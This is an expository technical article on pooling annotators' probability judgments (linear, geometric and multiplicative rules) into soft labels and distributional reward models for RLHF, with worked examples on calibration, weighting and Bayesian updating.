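# Probabilistic opinion pooling for soft labels and distributional reward models

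## What annotators report and what it means to pool it

Opinion pooling combines several people's probability judgments into a single probability distribution. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, mostly with panels of experts in mind. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) begins with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A policymaker may need one summary of their views.

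Machine learning has the same problem. Developers pay people, whom the field calls annotators, to label images, grade answers or compare two replies from a chatbot, and they often show one item to several annotators, who may disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes two ways of dealing with the disagreement: a learning method that takes in the conflicting labels as they are, or a step that merges them into one training target. The merging step is opinion pooling, whether or not the developers call it that. (Training on the conflicting labels as they are often comes to the same thing, since the training loss then does the merging.)

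### Forms of input

A hard label is the single category that an annotator picks. It assigns probability 1 to that category and 0 to all the others, so it omits the annotator's uncertainty. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give an example in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. If every annotator is 51% sure that an image shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another, they all give the same hard label, and the labels look unanimous even though each annotator was nearly undecided.

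A soft label is a probability distribution over categories used as a training target, such as 0.7 for "accurate" and 0.3 for "inaccurate". Developers can build one by counting hard labels, so that seven "accurate" votes out of ten become 0.7, or by asking annotators for probabilities directly.

Collins and colleagues asked 248 people directly for probabilities, using photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Each annotator named the most probable category and gave it a probability, could do the same for the second most probable, and ticked any category that the image definitely did not show. Such answers can leave some probability unassigned, so the distribution that enters the pool depends partly on how the researchers assign the rest. If someone gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", spreading the remaining 10% evenly over the other eight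 categories adds 1.25% to each. If the annotator has ruled out the six kinds of animal, the researchers can instead give 5% each to "airplane" and "ship".

Confidence judgments are a coarser kind of report. In *SCRum-9* (2025), annotators labelled the stance of social media posts about rumours and added a confidence score, which some of the labelling methods use to weight the votes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had annotators answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits that an image might show, and converted the answers into a distribution over the ten digits and an eleventh label for images that resemble no digit. The pooled result depends on how much probability is assigned to an "unsure".

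Annotators can also grade a response on a rating scale, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) distinguishes such ordinal ratings from nominal ones, whose categories have no order. A 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1, but "truck" is not between "frog" and "ship". A single point on the scale is a hard label. The shares of annotators who chose each point form a distribution. Lyu and colleagues call this the human judgment distribution, but caution that a handful of annotators may not match the population they come from. An annotator who hesitates between grades could also spread probability over the scale directly.

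### Opinion profiles and pooling rules

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, supply most of the vocabulary. An opinion profile is the list of probability distributions, one per annotator, that someone wants to pool. A pooling rule (they write "pooling function") takes an opinion profile and returns one probability distribution. Let $P_i(k)$ be the probability that annotator $i$, out of $n$ annotators, gives to category $k$, and let $P(k)$ be the pooled probability. The three main rules are:

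$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Linear:}\quad & P(k) = w_1P_1(k) + \dots + w_nP_n(k)\\
\text{Geometric:}\quad & P(k) = c\,P_1(k)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(k)^{w_n}\\
\text{Multiplicative:}\quad & P(k) = c\,P_0(k)\,P_1(k)\cdots P_n(k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are fixed, non-negative and sum to 1, so equal weights are each $1/n$. The constant $c$ makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1, and its value depends on the profile. The calibrating function $P_0$ is a probability distribution fixed in advance by whoever does the pooling. If it gives every category the same probability, it drops out of the formula. Geometric pooling is also called logarithmic pooling. It differs from multiplicative pooling mainly in that its exponents sum to 1, whereas multiplicative pooling gives every annotator's probability an exponent of 1.

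The categories here are exclusive and cover every possibility. Any set of them is an event, such as "a rating of at least 2", and the probability of an event is the sum of its categories' probabilities. Dietrich and List define the geometric and multiplicative rules only for annotators who give every category a probability above zero. This restriction matters in practice because a hard label gives every category but one a probability of zero. If one annotator puts all probability on "accurate" and another puts it all on "inaccurate", the product of their probabilities is zero for every category, and no constant can rescale the products into a distribution. Linear pooling still gives a distribution in this case because it averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

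### Reward models

Developers train a reward model on human judgments so that it can score an AI system's responses. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards behaviour that earns a higher reward, but people cannot practicably supply every reward by hand. Instead, they answer a limited number of queries, and the reward model learns from the answers to produce the rest. For language models, Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps: annotators rank several outputs, developers aggregate the rankings wherever more than one annotator judged the same output, a reward model learns from the result, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Pooling happens in the second step, so its effects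 on the judgments carry through to the reward model and the tuned language model.

Annotators seldom write down a reward. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two responses is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

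$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2 that an annotator prefers A, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training searches for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. Adding 100 to every reward does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards. A single response's reward is therefore not a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that applications that need a calibrated probability, such as a safety filter, have to add a separate step to obtain it.

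A distributional reward model outputs a distribution over ratings or rewards instead of one number. On a 5-point scale the output is five probabilities; on a continuous scale it might be a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The distribution can distinguish a response that everybody rates 3 from one that half the annotators rate 1 and the other half rate 5, even though both have the same average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of this approach, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

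Researchers use the distribution to represent different things. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, want a distribution because the reward model may be mistaken, so a wide one signals doubt about what the reward should be. Lyu and colleagues start with a language model judge that already gives a probability to each rating. They leave the model itself unchanged and train a small correction to its internal activations to bring its output closer to the distribution of human judgments. In their work, a wide distribution signals that people's ratings differ, even if the model has predicted those ratings perfectly.

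### Three meanings of one number

The ambiguity starts with the annotators. Suppose one of them reports 0.7.

An annotator's number may be the probability of a fact, such as a 70% chance that the response is accurate, where accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A single case cannot show that 0.7 was wrong. Checking it takes many cases, because an annotator is calibrated if about 70% of the responses they rate at 0.7 turn out to be accurate. If a colleague reports 0.2 for the same response, the two disagree about that fact, and a fact-check will show who was closer.

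Alternatively, 0.7 may measure how strongly this annotator prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85 and implies that the annotator would pick A seven times in ten. If a colleague reports 0.2, the two want different things from a response, and both reports can be correct. The model uses one number for both strength of preference and frequency of choice, but these can differ. Someone who is quite certain of a slight preference for A would pick it nearly every time, which gives a frequency close to 1 even though the strength of preference is barely above one half.

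Or 0.7 may be the share of people who would choose A. A large enough poll can check this claim about a population on a single item, but the share doesn't show how sure any individual is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from a separate utility for each annotator, adds random noise so that each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and then averages the choice probabilities over annotators into a "pooled win probability". A value of 0.7 can come from ten annotators who each choose A 70% of the time, or from seven who almost always choose A and three who almost never do. A developer would probably want to treat these two groups differently.

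*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the data are genuinely uncertain, the distribution of annotators' labels is itself the correct training target. This seems right when a soft label is meant to give the share of people who choose each answer, since the model should predict that distribution. It is harder to accept when the label is meant to give the probability that a statement is true. If 70% of annotators call a false statement accurate, 0.7 describes their answers well but is a poor estimate of the probability that the statement is accurate.

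Annotation instructions often blur these meanings. Collins and colleagues asked for the annotator's own probabilities but also told annotators to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, which invites an estimate of a share. One level of the confidence scale in *SCRum-9* is for annotators who are fairly sure of their label but think that others may well choose differently, so a single score records both their confidence and the disagreement they expect. Coyne lists wordings that separate the meanings. Annotators can be asked whether, given what they know, an output is true, whether most people would find it offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. The last wording invites a decision. Coyne treats a plain question about which output someone prefers similarly, since it need not request evidence about anything. An instruction such as "Evaluate whether this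 output is offensive" can be read in any of these ways, and the resulting label doesn't show which reading the annotator used.

### Aims and information

Dietrich and List draw two further distinctions on which the choice of a pooling rule turns.

Pooling can have a procedural aim, which is to represent the individual opinions fairly, or an epistemic aim, which is to reflect the evidence or track the truth. When some annotators are more reliable than others, an epistemic aim favours giving the reliable ones more influence, while a procedural aim may require equal weight for all. Questions about accuracy call for an epistemic aim. Reports of preference fit a procedural one more naturally, at least where the annotators' wishes are supposed to count because of whom they represent, which Coyne calls the authority model of annotation. Estimating a population share is an epistemic task, since there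 is a correct answer, but that answer summarises what people think, so a representative sample may serve better than a panel of experts.

The information behind the opinions can also be shared or private. When it is shared, all annotators have exactly the same information, and their probabilities differ only because they interpret it differently. Three people who read the same response and the same source document are roughly in this position. When it is private, each annotator has evidence that nobody else has, and all they share is some fixed background. Three people who each consult a different source come closer to this, though they have still all read the response. Dietrich and List present these as two extremes with many cases in between, such as evidence that only some annotators share, or private evidence that is correlated. Most annotation projects probably fall between the extremes.

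The distinctions matter because Dietrich and List argue for linear pooling on procedural grounds, but on epistemic grounds they argue for geometric pooling when information is shared and multiplicative pooling when it is private.

### Two running examples

Two small opinion profiles will serve to compare the rules.

In the accuracy example, three annotators give probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 that a response is accurate. With the categories in the order "accurate", "inaccurate", the profile is (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.1). The annotators are judging a single fact, and the aim is epistemic. All three would give the hard label "accurate", so a majority vote would hide the differences in their confidence. The example leaves open whether they worked from the same source or three separate ones, because the answer affects which pooling rule is suitable.

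In the rating example, two annotators rate a response on a 3-point scale, where 1 is poor and 3 is good. One reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). These distributions are mirror images, with expected ratings of 1.5 and 2.5. They can be interpreted in two ways. The annotators may be applying a fixed rubric under which the response has one correct grade. Each distribution then represents an annotator's uncertainty about that grade, and at least one annotator leans the wrong way. Or the annotators may be reporting their own differing tastes, each with some wavering, in which case there is no correct grade.

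## Linear pooling: averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling gives each category the weighted average of the probabilities that the annotators assigned to it. With equal weights, the accuracy example comes out at

$$P(\text{accurate}) = \frac{0.6+0.8+0.9}{3} \approx 0.767,$$

which leaves 0.233 for "inaccurate". The rating example becomes (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), with an expected rating of 2.0.

The weights can differ. The three epidemiologists' forecasts for polio (20%, 60% and 70%) average 50% with equal weights. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that the third might get less weight if her research is not directly on polio. With weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, the pooled figure falls to 46%. If one person has all the weight, the pooled distribution is theirs, which the literature calls a dictatorship.

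The usual reference for linear pooling is Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961), though Dietrich and List note that the rule may go back to Laplace. Stone considered groups that have to act on their opinions, and asked when a decision based on the pool does at least as well as the worst decision a member would have made alone. Even this depends on the case, and the paper gives two sets of sufficient conditions, one for groups of two and another that restricts the available decisions and their payoffs.

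### Vote shares as linear pools

A soft label built by counting votes is the equal-weight linear pool of the annotators' hard labels. If seven of ten annotators vote "accurate", the soft label is the average of seven copies of (1, 0) and three of (0, 1), which is (0.7, 0.3). A developer who counts votes has chosen a pooling rule, and one who trains on the separate hard labels with the standard cross-entropy loss has in effect chosen the same one.

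Pooling hard labels can give a different result from pooling the probabilities behind them. In the accuracy example, the vote share for "accurate" is 1, while the average probability is 0.767. Vote shares match average probabilities in the long run only if annotators choose each category as often as they think it probable, so that someone who is 60% sure says "accurate" in 60% of such cases. Annotators who always choose the most likely category don't do this, so a developer who wants the average of their probabilities generally has to ask for them.

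### Why two requirements leave only averaging

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that two plausible requirements rule out every alternative to averaging. One is eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the annotators' probabilities for that event. The other is unanimity preservation: if all annotators report the same distribution, that distribution is the pooled one. In Dietrich and List's statement of the theorem, if there are more than two categories and the rule must accept every possible opinion profile, only linear pooling rules meet both requirements. (The original papers used a slightly different unanimity condition, under which an event keeps probability zero if everyone gives it zero.)

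The reasoning is short enough to sketch for three categories, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Eventwise independence means that each event $A$ has its own function $D_A$, which turns the list of annotators' probabilities for $A$ into a pooled probability. Let $x$ be the list for $a$ and $y$ the list for $b$. The probabilities of exclusive events add up, both for each annotator and in the pool, so

$$D_{a\text{ or }b}(x+y) = D_a(x) + D_b(y).$$

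Now suppose everyone reports the same distribution, with zero for $b$. Unanimity preservation then makes the pooled probability of $b$ zero as well, so $D_b(0)=0$, and likewise $D_a(0)=0$. Setting $y=0$ in the equation shows that $D_{a\text{ or }b}$ is the same function as $D_a$, and setting $x=0$ shows that it is the same as $D_b$. Repeating this for the other pairs leaves a single function $D$ for all of these events, with

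$$D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y).$$

The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums with nonnegative weights, $D(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Since $D$ must equal 1 when every $x_i$ is 1, the weights sum to 1.

The third category is essential because it absorbs whatever probability $a$ and $b$ leave over, so $x$ and $y$ can vary separately. With two categories, $y$ is always $1-x$, and many non-linear rules, including the median, also meet the theorem's conditions. In the accuracy example, the median gives 0.8 for "accurate" and 0.2 for "inaccurate", which sum to 1. On a 3-point scale, the medians need not sum to 1. If a third annotator joins the rating example and reports (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the medians are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7. Rescaling them would make the pooled probability of each rating depend on the probabilities of the other ratings, which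 violates eventwise independence. The theorem therefore singles out linear pooling for the rating scale but not for the two-category accuracy question.

Whether comparisons between responses must be pooled linearly can depend on the number of responses. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, extend the theorem to collections of events that leave out some combinations. One application is to probabilities of statements of the form "x is better than y", which may express beliefs about a correct ranking or vague preferences. A single pair of responses gives only one such statement and its negation, so non-linear rules remain possible. With three responses, the statements constrain one another, since no consistent ranking puts x above y, y above z and z above x. Their results then allow only linear pooling, provided that the unanimity requirement also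 covers certain conditional beliefs.

Eventwise independence alone is a weaker restriction, since it allows rules that change a unanimous report. For example, a rule could give 90% of the weight to the average of the annotators' probabilities and 10% to a fixed uniform distribution. The pooled probability of an event would still depend only on the annotators' probabilities for that event. Label smoothing, a common training technique that mixes a little uniform probability into every target, also changes unanimous reports in this way.

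### One weight per annotator

Each annotator's weight must be the same for all events. This is inconvenient, because an annotator may be good at recognising poor responses but no better than others at telling middling ones from good ones.

Suppose the first annotator in the rating example has this skill, and a developer gives them a weight of 0.8 for rating 1 and 0.5 for the other two ratings. The second annotator gets weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The pooled probability of rating 1 is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, while ratings 2 and 3 stay at 0.30 and 0.35. These sum to 1.15, so they are not a probability distribution. Rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers rating 2 to about 0.26, even though both annotators gave it 0.30.

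The restriction applies within each item's distribution. A developer who pools each item separately can give a chemist more weight on chemistry answers than on poems, as long as the chemist's weight is the same for every category of a given item.

### Merging categories

McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalization, the property that narrowing the set of events before pooling gives the same result as narrowing it afterwards. Merging categories is one way to narrow the set. If a developer merges ratings 2 and 3 into "acceptable", the annotators' distributions become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), and their linear pool is (0.35, 0.65). Pooling first and then merging gives the same result, since 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65.

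Geometric pooling lacks this property. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who each give "no rain" a probability of 1/2 but divide the other half differently between light and heavy rain. If the categories are "rain" and "no rain", geometric pooling leaves "no rain" at 0.5. If light and heavy rain are separate categories, the pooled probability of "no rain" rises to about 0.51 (0.52 in their rounding), although neither person's opinion about "no rain" has changed. Linear pooling gives "no rain" 0.5 in both cases.

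Marginalization matters for datasets that people reuse. If one team trains on a 5-point scale and another collapses it to "good" and "bad", linear pooling ensures that their targets agree. This guarantee covers merging categories, but not deleting one and rescaling the others. Deleting a category is a form of updating on evidence that it is not the true one, and linear pooling is not externally Bayesian, so the result can depend on whether the deletion happens before or after pooling.

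### The procedural case

Dietrich and List trace eventwise independence to a democratic idea, that the group's opinion on an issue should depend on its members' opinions on that issue and nothing else. The rule is also easy to apply because a panel can deal with one event at a time. And it prevents agenda manipulation, in which whoever sets the questions changes an answer by adding or removing other questions. Adding "hail" to the list of events cannot change the pooled probability of "snow". By the same reasoning, splitting "inaccurate" into "harmlessly inaccurate" and "harmfully inaccurate" cannot change the pooled probability of "accurate", provided that the annotators' own probabilities for "accurate" stay put. (They may not, if people tend to spread probability over however many options they see.)

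These arguments seem strong when annotators report their own tastes. If the ratings in the example are read that way, the pool (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) reflects both camps and gives each annotator's preferences equal weight.

Eventwise independence is less appealing for events that nobody would ask about. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on people's probabilities for that combination when their separate views on snow and on wind are available. On a rating scale, "a rating of 1 or 3" is similarly artificial, but "a rating of at least 2" is natural, and a developer might well want its pooled probability not to depend on how annotators divide the remaining probability.

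### Averages of calibrated forecasts

The epistemic case against linear pooling starts from the fact that an average always lies within the range of the opinions it combines. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging lowers the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but many people intuitively think the agreement should raise it, especially if the two doctors relied on different evidence.

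Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) generalize this in *Combining probability forecasts*. If two or more forecasters are each calibrated and their forecasts differ, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 or 1.

A small example shows how this happens. Take 1,000 responses, half of them accurate. Two annotators each consult a separate source, which gives the right verdict 80% of the time whether or not the response is accurate, and the sources' errors are unrelated. An annotator reports 0.8 if the source supports the response and 0.2 if it doesn't. Each annotator is perfectly calibrated, since 400 of the 500 responses that they rate at 0.8 are accurate. Combining them gives:

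| Reports | Accurate responses | Inaccurate responses | Linear pool | Actual share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 160 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 20 | 320 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

When the annotators agree, their average is underconfident because it ignores that two separate sources support the same verdict. This can happen even when their evidence isn't independent. If one annotator always reports the base rate of 0.5 and the other always knows the answer, both are calibrated, but their average is 0.75 for responses that are always accurate and 0.25 for responses that never are.

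How far to move the average depends on how much information the annotators share. If both annotators in the table had used the same source, they would have given identical reports and 0.8 would have been correct. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model this overlap in information and show how it changes the best amount of "extremizing", which means moving an average forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

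Ranjan and Gneiting propose a correction called the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the average through a curve, the cumulative distribution function $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a beta distribution:

$$P(\text{accurate}) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(w_1P_1(\text{accurate}) + \dots + w_nP_n(\text{accurate})\big).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ the curve is a straight line and the rule reduces to linear pooling. With $\alpha=\beta=3$ it maps 0.8 to 0.942 and 0.2 to 0.058 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which almost exactly corrects the pooled probabilities in the table. But the rule then no longer preserves unanimity, since two reports of 0.8 no longer give 0.8. Fitting the curve also requires past cases with known outcomes.

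*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the correction to distributions over numbers by applying the curve to cumulative probabilities, which on a rating scale are the probabilities of "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on. With $\alpha=\beta=3$, this turns the (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) from the rating example into roughly (0.24, 0.53, 0.24). The change might be reasonable if the response has one correct grade and past data support the curve. If the annotators have different tastes, the result wrongly suggests agreement on a rating to which neither gave more than 0.30.

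The objection from calibration also assumes that the annotators are calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports Hora's 2004 finding that averaging can improve calibration when individual forecasts are overconfident. Suppose the annotators in the table overrate their sources and report 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Each is badly overconfident alone, but when both report 0.95, the average is 0.95 and the actual share is 0.94. The underconfidence introduced by averaging nearly cancels the annotators' overconfidence. A developer can check whether this happens in a real project only on items whose answers are known.

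The objection largely disappears when the target is the share of the population that would choose each category. Hard labels from a random sample average out to the right answer, and sharpening that average would make it less accurate.

### Who is in the pool, and with what weight

In a linear pool, weights matter only where annotators disagree. Moving 0.1 of the weight from one annotator to another changes the pooled probability by 0.1 times the difference between the probabilities they report. The effect of the weights therefore depends on how often and by how much different kinds of annotators disagree.

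*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how often crowdworkers and experts disagree. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point preference scale. Jha focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, so each group has a single label and there are no split votes to resolve. The groups gave different labels (A better, B better or a tie) on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

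For those reversed comparisons, the weights alone determine the soft label. If both experts choose A and both crowdworkers choose B, equal weights give A a probability of 0.5. Doubling each expert's weight raises it to 0.67. If everyone is weighted equally but six more crowdworkers are recruited and also choose B, the probability is 0.2. A developer who uses equal weights by default therefore sets each group's total weight by deciding how many of its members to hire.

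Jha's figures compare majority labels, not pooled probabilities. The comparisons on which both groups were internally unanimous are probably the easier ones, so Jha treats 9.2% as a floor. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

The six models ranked the same under expert and crowd labels despite the disagreements. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, changing the annotators would have an 86% chance of altering at least one model's rank. Jha also expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models, because they learn from individual items, where errors in opposite directions need not cancel as they do in a win rate. Jha did not train a reward model to test this.

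The study doesn't show that the experts were more accurate than the crowd, since the comparisons have no independently known answer, so it doesn't justify giving the experts more weight. The two experts on an item also disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so a single weight for "experts" would treat quite different judges as interchangeable. Language models aren't neutral judges either, since all three that Jha tried agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

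When the aim is epistemic and some answers are known, track records can set the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew cite Raiffa's 1968 result that, if a linear pool is to stay linear after learning a new fact, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to that fact. Two annotators with equal weights who gave 0.9 and 0.3 to a statement that proves true would then have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If they regard the test questions as unrelated, ten such results would make the ratio of their weights about 59,000 to 1, so the pool would be effectively a dictatorship of the first annotator. The formula works as if exactly one annotator had the right probabilities and the task were to identify that person, which is a poor description of most annotation projects.

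Track records also aren't enough to set the weights if annotators' evidence overlaps. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (1991) derives the best linear weights for people who start from the same prior distribution and then see different but correlated data. Five annotators who consult the same website may each be reliable, but together they deserve much less weight than five who consult different sources.

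When the aim is procedural, accuracy on test questions is irrelevant. Equal weights represent the people the developer hired. If those people are meant to represent a wider population, each group's total weight should match its share of that population. For example, if crowdworkers represent 90% of the intended users and experts represent 10%, the soft label for A should be 0.1 in Jha's reversed comparisons, where the experts choose A and the crowd chooses B, no matter how much more the experts know.

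## Geometric pooling: averaging the log-probabilities

Geometric pooling also takes an average, but on a logarithmic scale. It works in two steps. The first computes the weighted geometric average of the annotators' probabilities for each category. With three equally weighted annotators this is the cube root of the product, so the accuracy example gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accurate:}\quad & (0.6\times0.8\times0.9)^{1/3} \approx 0.756\\
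\text{inaccurate:}\quad & (0.4\times0.2\times0.1)^{1/3} = 0.2
\end{aligned}
$$

These numbers sum to 0.956. The second step divides both by that sum, which gives 0.791 for "accurate" and 0.209 for "inaccurate". Linear pooling gave 0.767 for "accurate".

For a yes/no question, geometric pooling simply averages the annotators' log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1\log\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} + \dots + w_n\log\frac{P_n}{1-P_n}.$$

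The three annotators' log-odds are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20, and their average, 1.33, converts back to a probability of 0.791. Since Bayesian evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the rule as an average of the experts' evidence. Engineers use the same rule to combine readings from several sensors, under names that include "log-linear pooling" and "Chernoff fusion" (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*).

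Many developers pool this way without using any of these names. A neural network classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for each category, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Averaging several networks' logits before the softmax is geometric pooling, whereas averaging their probabilities afterwards is linear pooling. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that this connection holds for any network that adds up logits from several components.

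The logarithmic scale stretches the ends of the probability range, so extreme reports have more influence. If one annotator says 0.5 and another 0.99, the linear pool is 0.745 and the geometric pool is 0.909. If the second annotator says 0.999 instead, the linear pool rises only to 0.750, but the geometric pool rises to 0.969. Few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%, so this sensitivity is a practical weakness.

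### Updating before or after pooling

The main argument for geometric pooling concerns new evidence. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every annotator's probabilities on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Dietrich and List credit the condition to Madansky (1964). They represent the evidence with a likelihood function $L$, where $L(k)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if $k$ is the true category. Updating multiplies the probability of each category by $L(k)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

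Suppose two annotators give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that a response is accurate. Both then read a fact-check that reports an error, and such a report is four times likelier if the response is inaccurate. Updating divides each annotator's odds of accuracy by four. The first annotator's odds fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 0.692, and the second's fall from 1 to 0.25, a probability of 0.2. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities that the response is accurate are:

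| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.446 | 0.368 |
| Geometric | 0.429 | 0.429 |

Linear pooling before the fact-check gives 0.7, which becomes 0.368 after the update. Geometric pooling before the fact-check gives odds of 3, the geometric average of 9 and 1, and the update divides these by four to give 0.75. Updating first gives individual odds of 2.25 and 0.25, whose geometric average is also 0.75.

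The general proof takes one line. If every annotator updates first, the geometric average for category $k$ is proportional to

$$\big(P_1(k)L(k)\big)^{w_1}\cdots\big(P_n(k)L(k)\big)^{w_n} = P_1(k)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(k)^{w_n}\,L(k)^{w_1+\dots+w_n}.$$

Because the weights sum to 1, the last factor is $L(k)$. The expression is therefore the geometric average of the original opinions multiplied by $L(k)$. Pooling first and then updating gives the same expression. Two probability distributions that are proportional to each other are equal, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference.

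The weights have to sum to 1 for this to work. If each of the two annotators had a weight of 1, updating before pooling would count the fact-check twice and give 0.36, while updating after pooling would count it once and give 0.692. Elkin and Pettigrew also describe rules with other weights as externally Bayesian, because they consider only evidence that eliminates categories. For such evidence, $L(k)$ is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it. A fallible fact-check shifts the probabilities without eliminating any category, so the weights must sum to 1.

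### Why linear pooling fails the test

Elkin and Pettigrew present Madansky's theorem for two people. Linear pooling gives the same result before or after updating on evidence only if one person has all the weight, the two agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the conclusion given the evidence. None of these holds in the fact-check example. Suppose the fact-checker reports an error for 20% of accurate responses and 80% of inaccurate ones. The first annotator should then have expected an error report with probability 0.26, and the second with probability 0.5.

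This difference accounts for the gap between 0.446 and 0.368. By Raiffa's reweighting formula, updating the linear pool also shifts weight towards the annotator who found the evidence more likely. The first annotator's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.34, so the new weighted average of 0.692 and 0.2 is 0.368. Pooling after the update keeps the weights equal and gives 0.446.

Elkin and Pettigrew use an example to question external Bayesianity. Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race, Fang thinks it probably lost, and both then read that it won. They started with equal weights, but Daniel made the better prediction, so perhaps he should get more weight in the forecast for today's race. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, report a similar objection by Lindley, who thought it perverse to fix the weights before seeing any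 evidence about relative expertise.

The complaint is reasonable, but it seems less serious for annotation than for a panel that makes one forecast. A single fact-check is a weak test of skill, since an annotator who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten. A developer can estimate skill from many past items and set the weights before pooling the next one. The weights then stay fixed within each item, so updating before pooling still gives the same result as updating afterward.

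When the order does matter, people can exploit it. Suppose a developer keeps a response in a dataset only if its pooled probability of accuracy is at least 0.4. With linear pooling, someone who wants to keep the response would release the fact-check before pooling, and someone who wants to remove it would wait until afterwards. Dietrich and List point out more generally that whoever controls when information is disclosed can influence the pooled opinion, possibly with good intentions.

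Faria and Smith mention Genest's point that an externally Bayesian group has a practical advantage because it need not meet again after new data arrive. A developer who has stored only the geometric pool of the annotators' opinions can apply a later fact-check directly to the stored soft label. The result is the same as if the developer had gone back to every annotator, provided that they would all have updated on the fact-check in the same way.

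### Shared evidence in annotation

Dietrich and List require every individual to receive the shared evidence and to use the same likelihood function, meaning that they agree on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. The annotators can still start with different probabilities. A fact-check or a source document shown to all annotators can meet both requirements. Multiplicative pooling is meant for evidence that only one annotator has seen, such as a search result.

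Annotators may also disagree about the strength of the same evidence. If the first annotator in the example trusts the fact-checker and divides the odds by 4, but the second is sceptical and divides by only 2, they share no likelihood function that the developer could apply to the pooled label. With equal weights, the developer would have to divide the pooled odds by the geometric average of 4 and 2, about 2.83, to match the result of pooling the annotators' updated labels. That requires asking each annotator how much they trust the fact-checker.

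Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), describes a more radical view that evidence is almost never fully shared. Two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles, so strictly speaking they learn different things. Two annotators may also read the same fact-check but notice different details. This probably matters little for a one-line verdict but more for a long source document.

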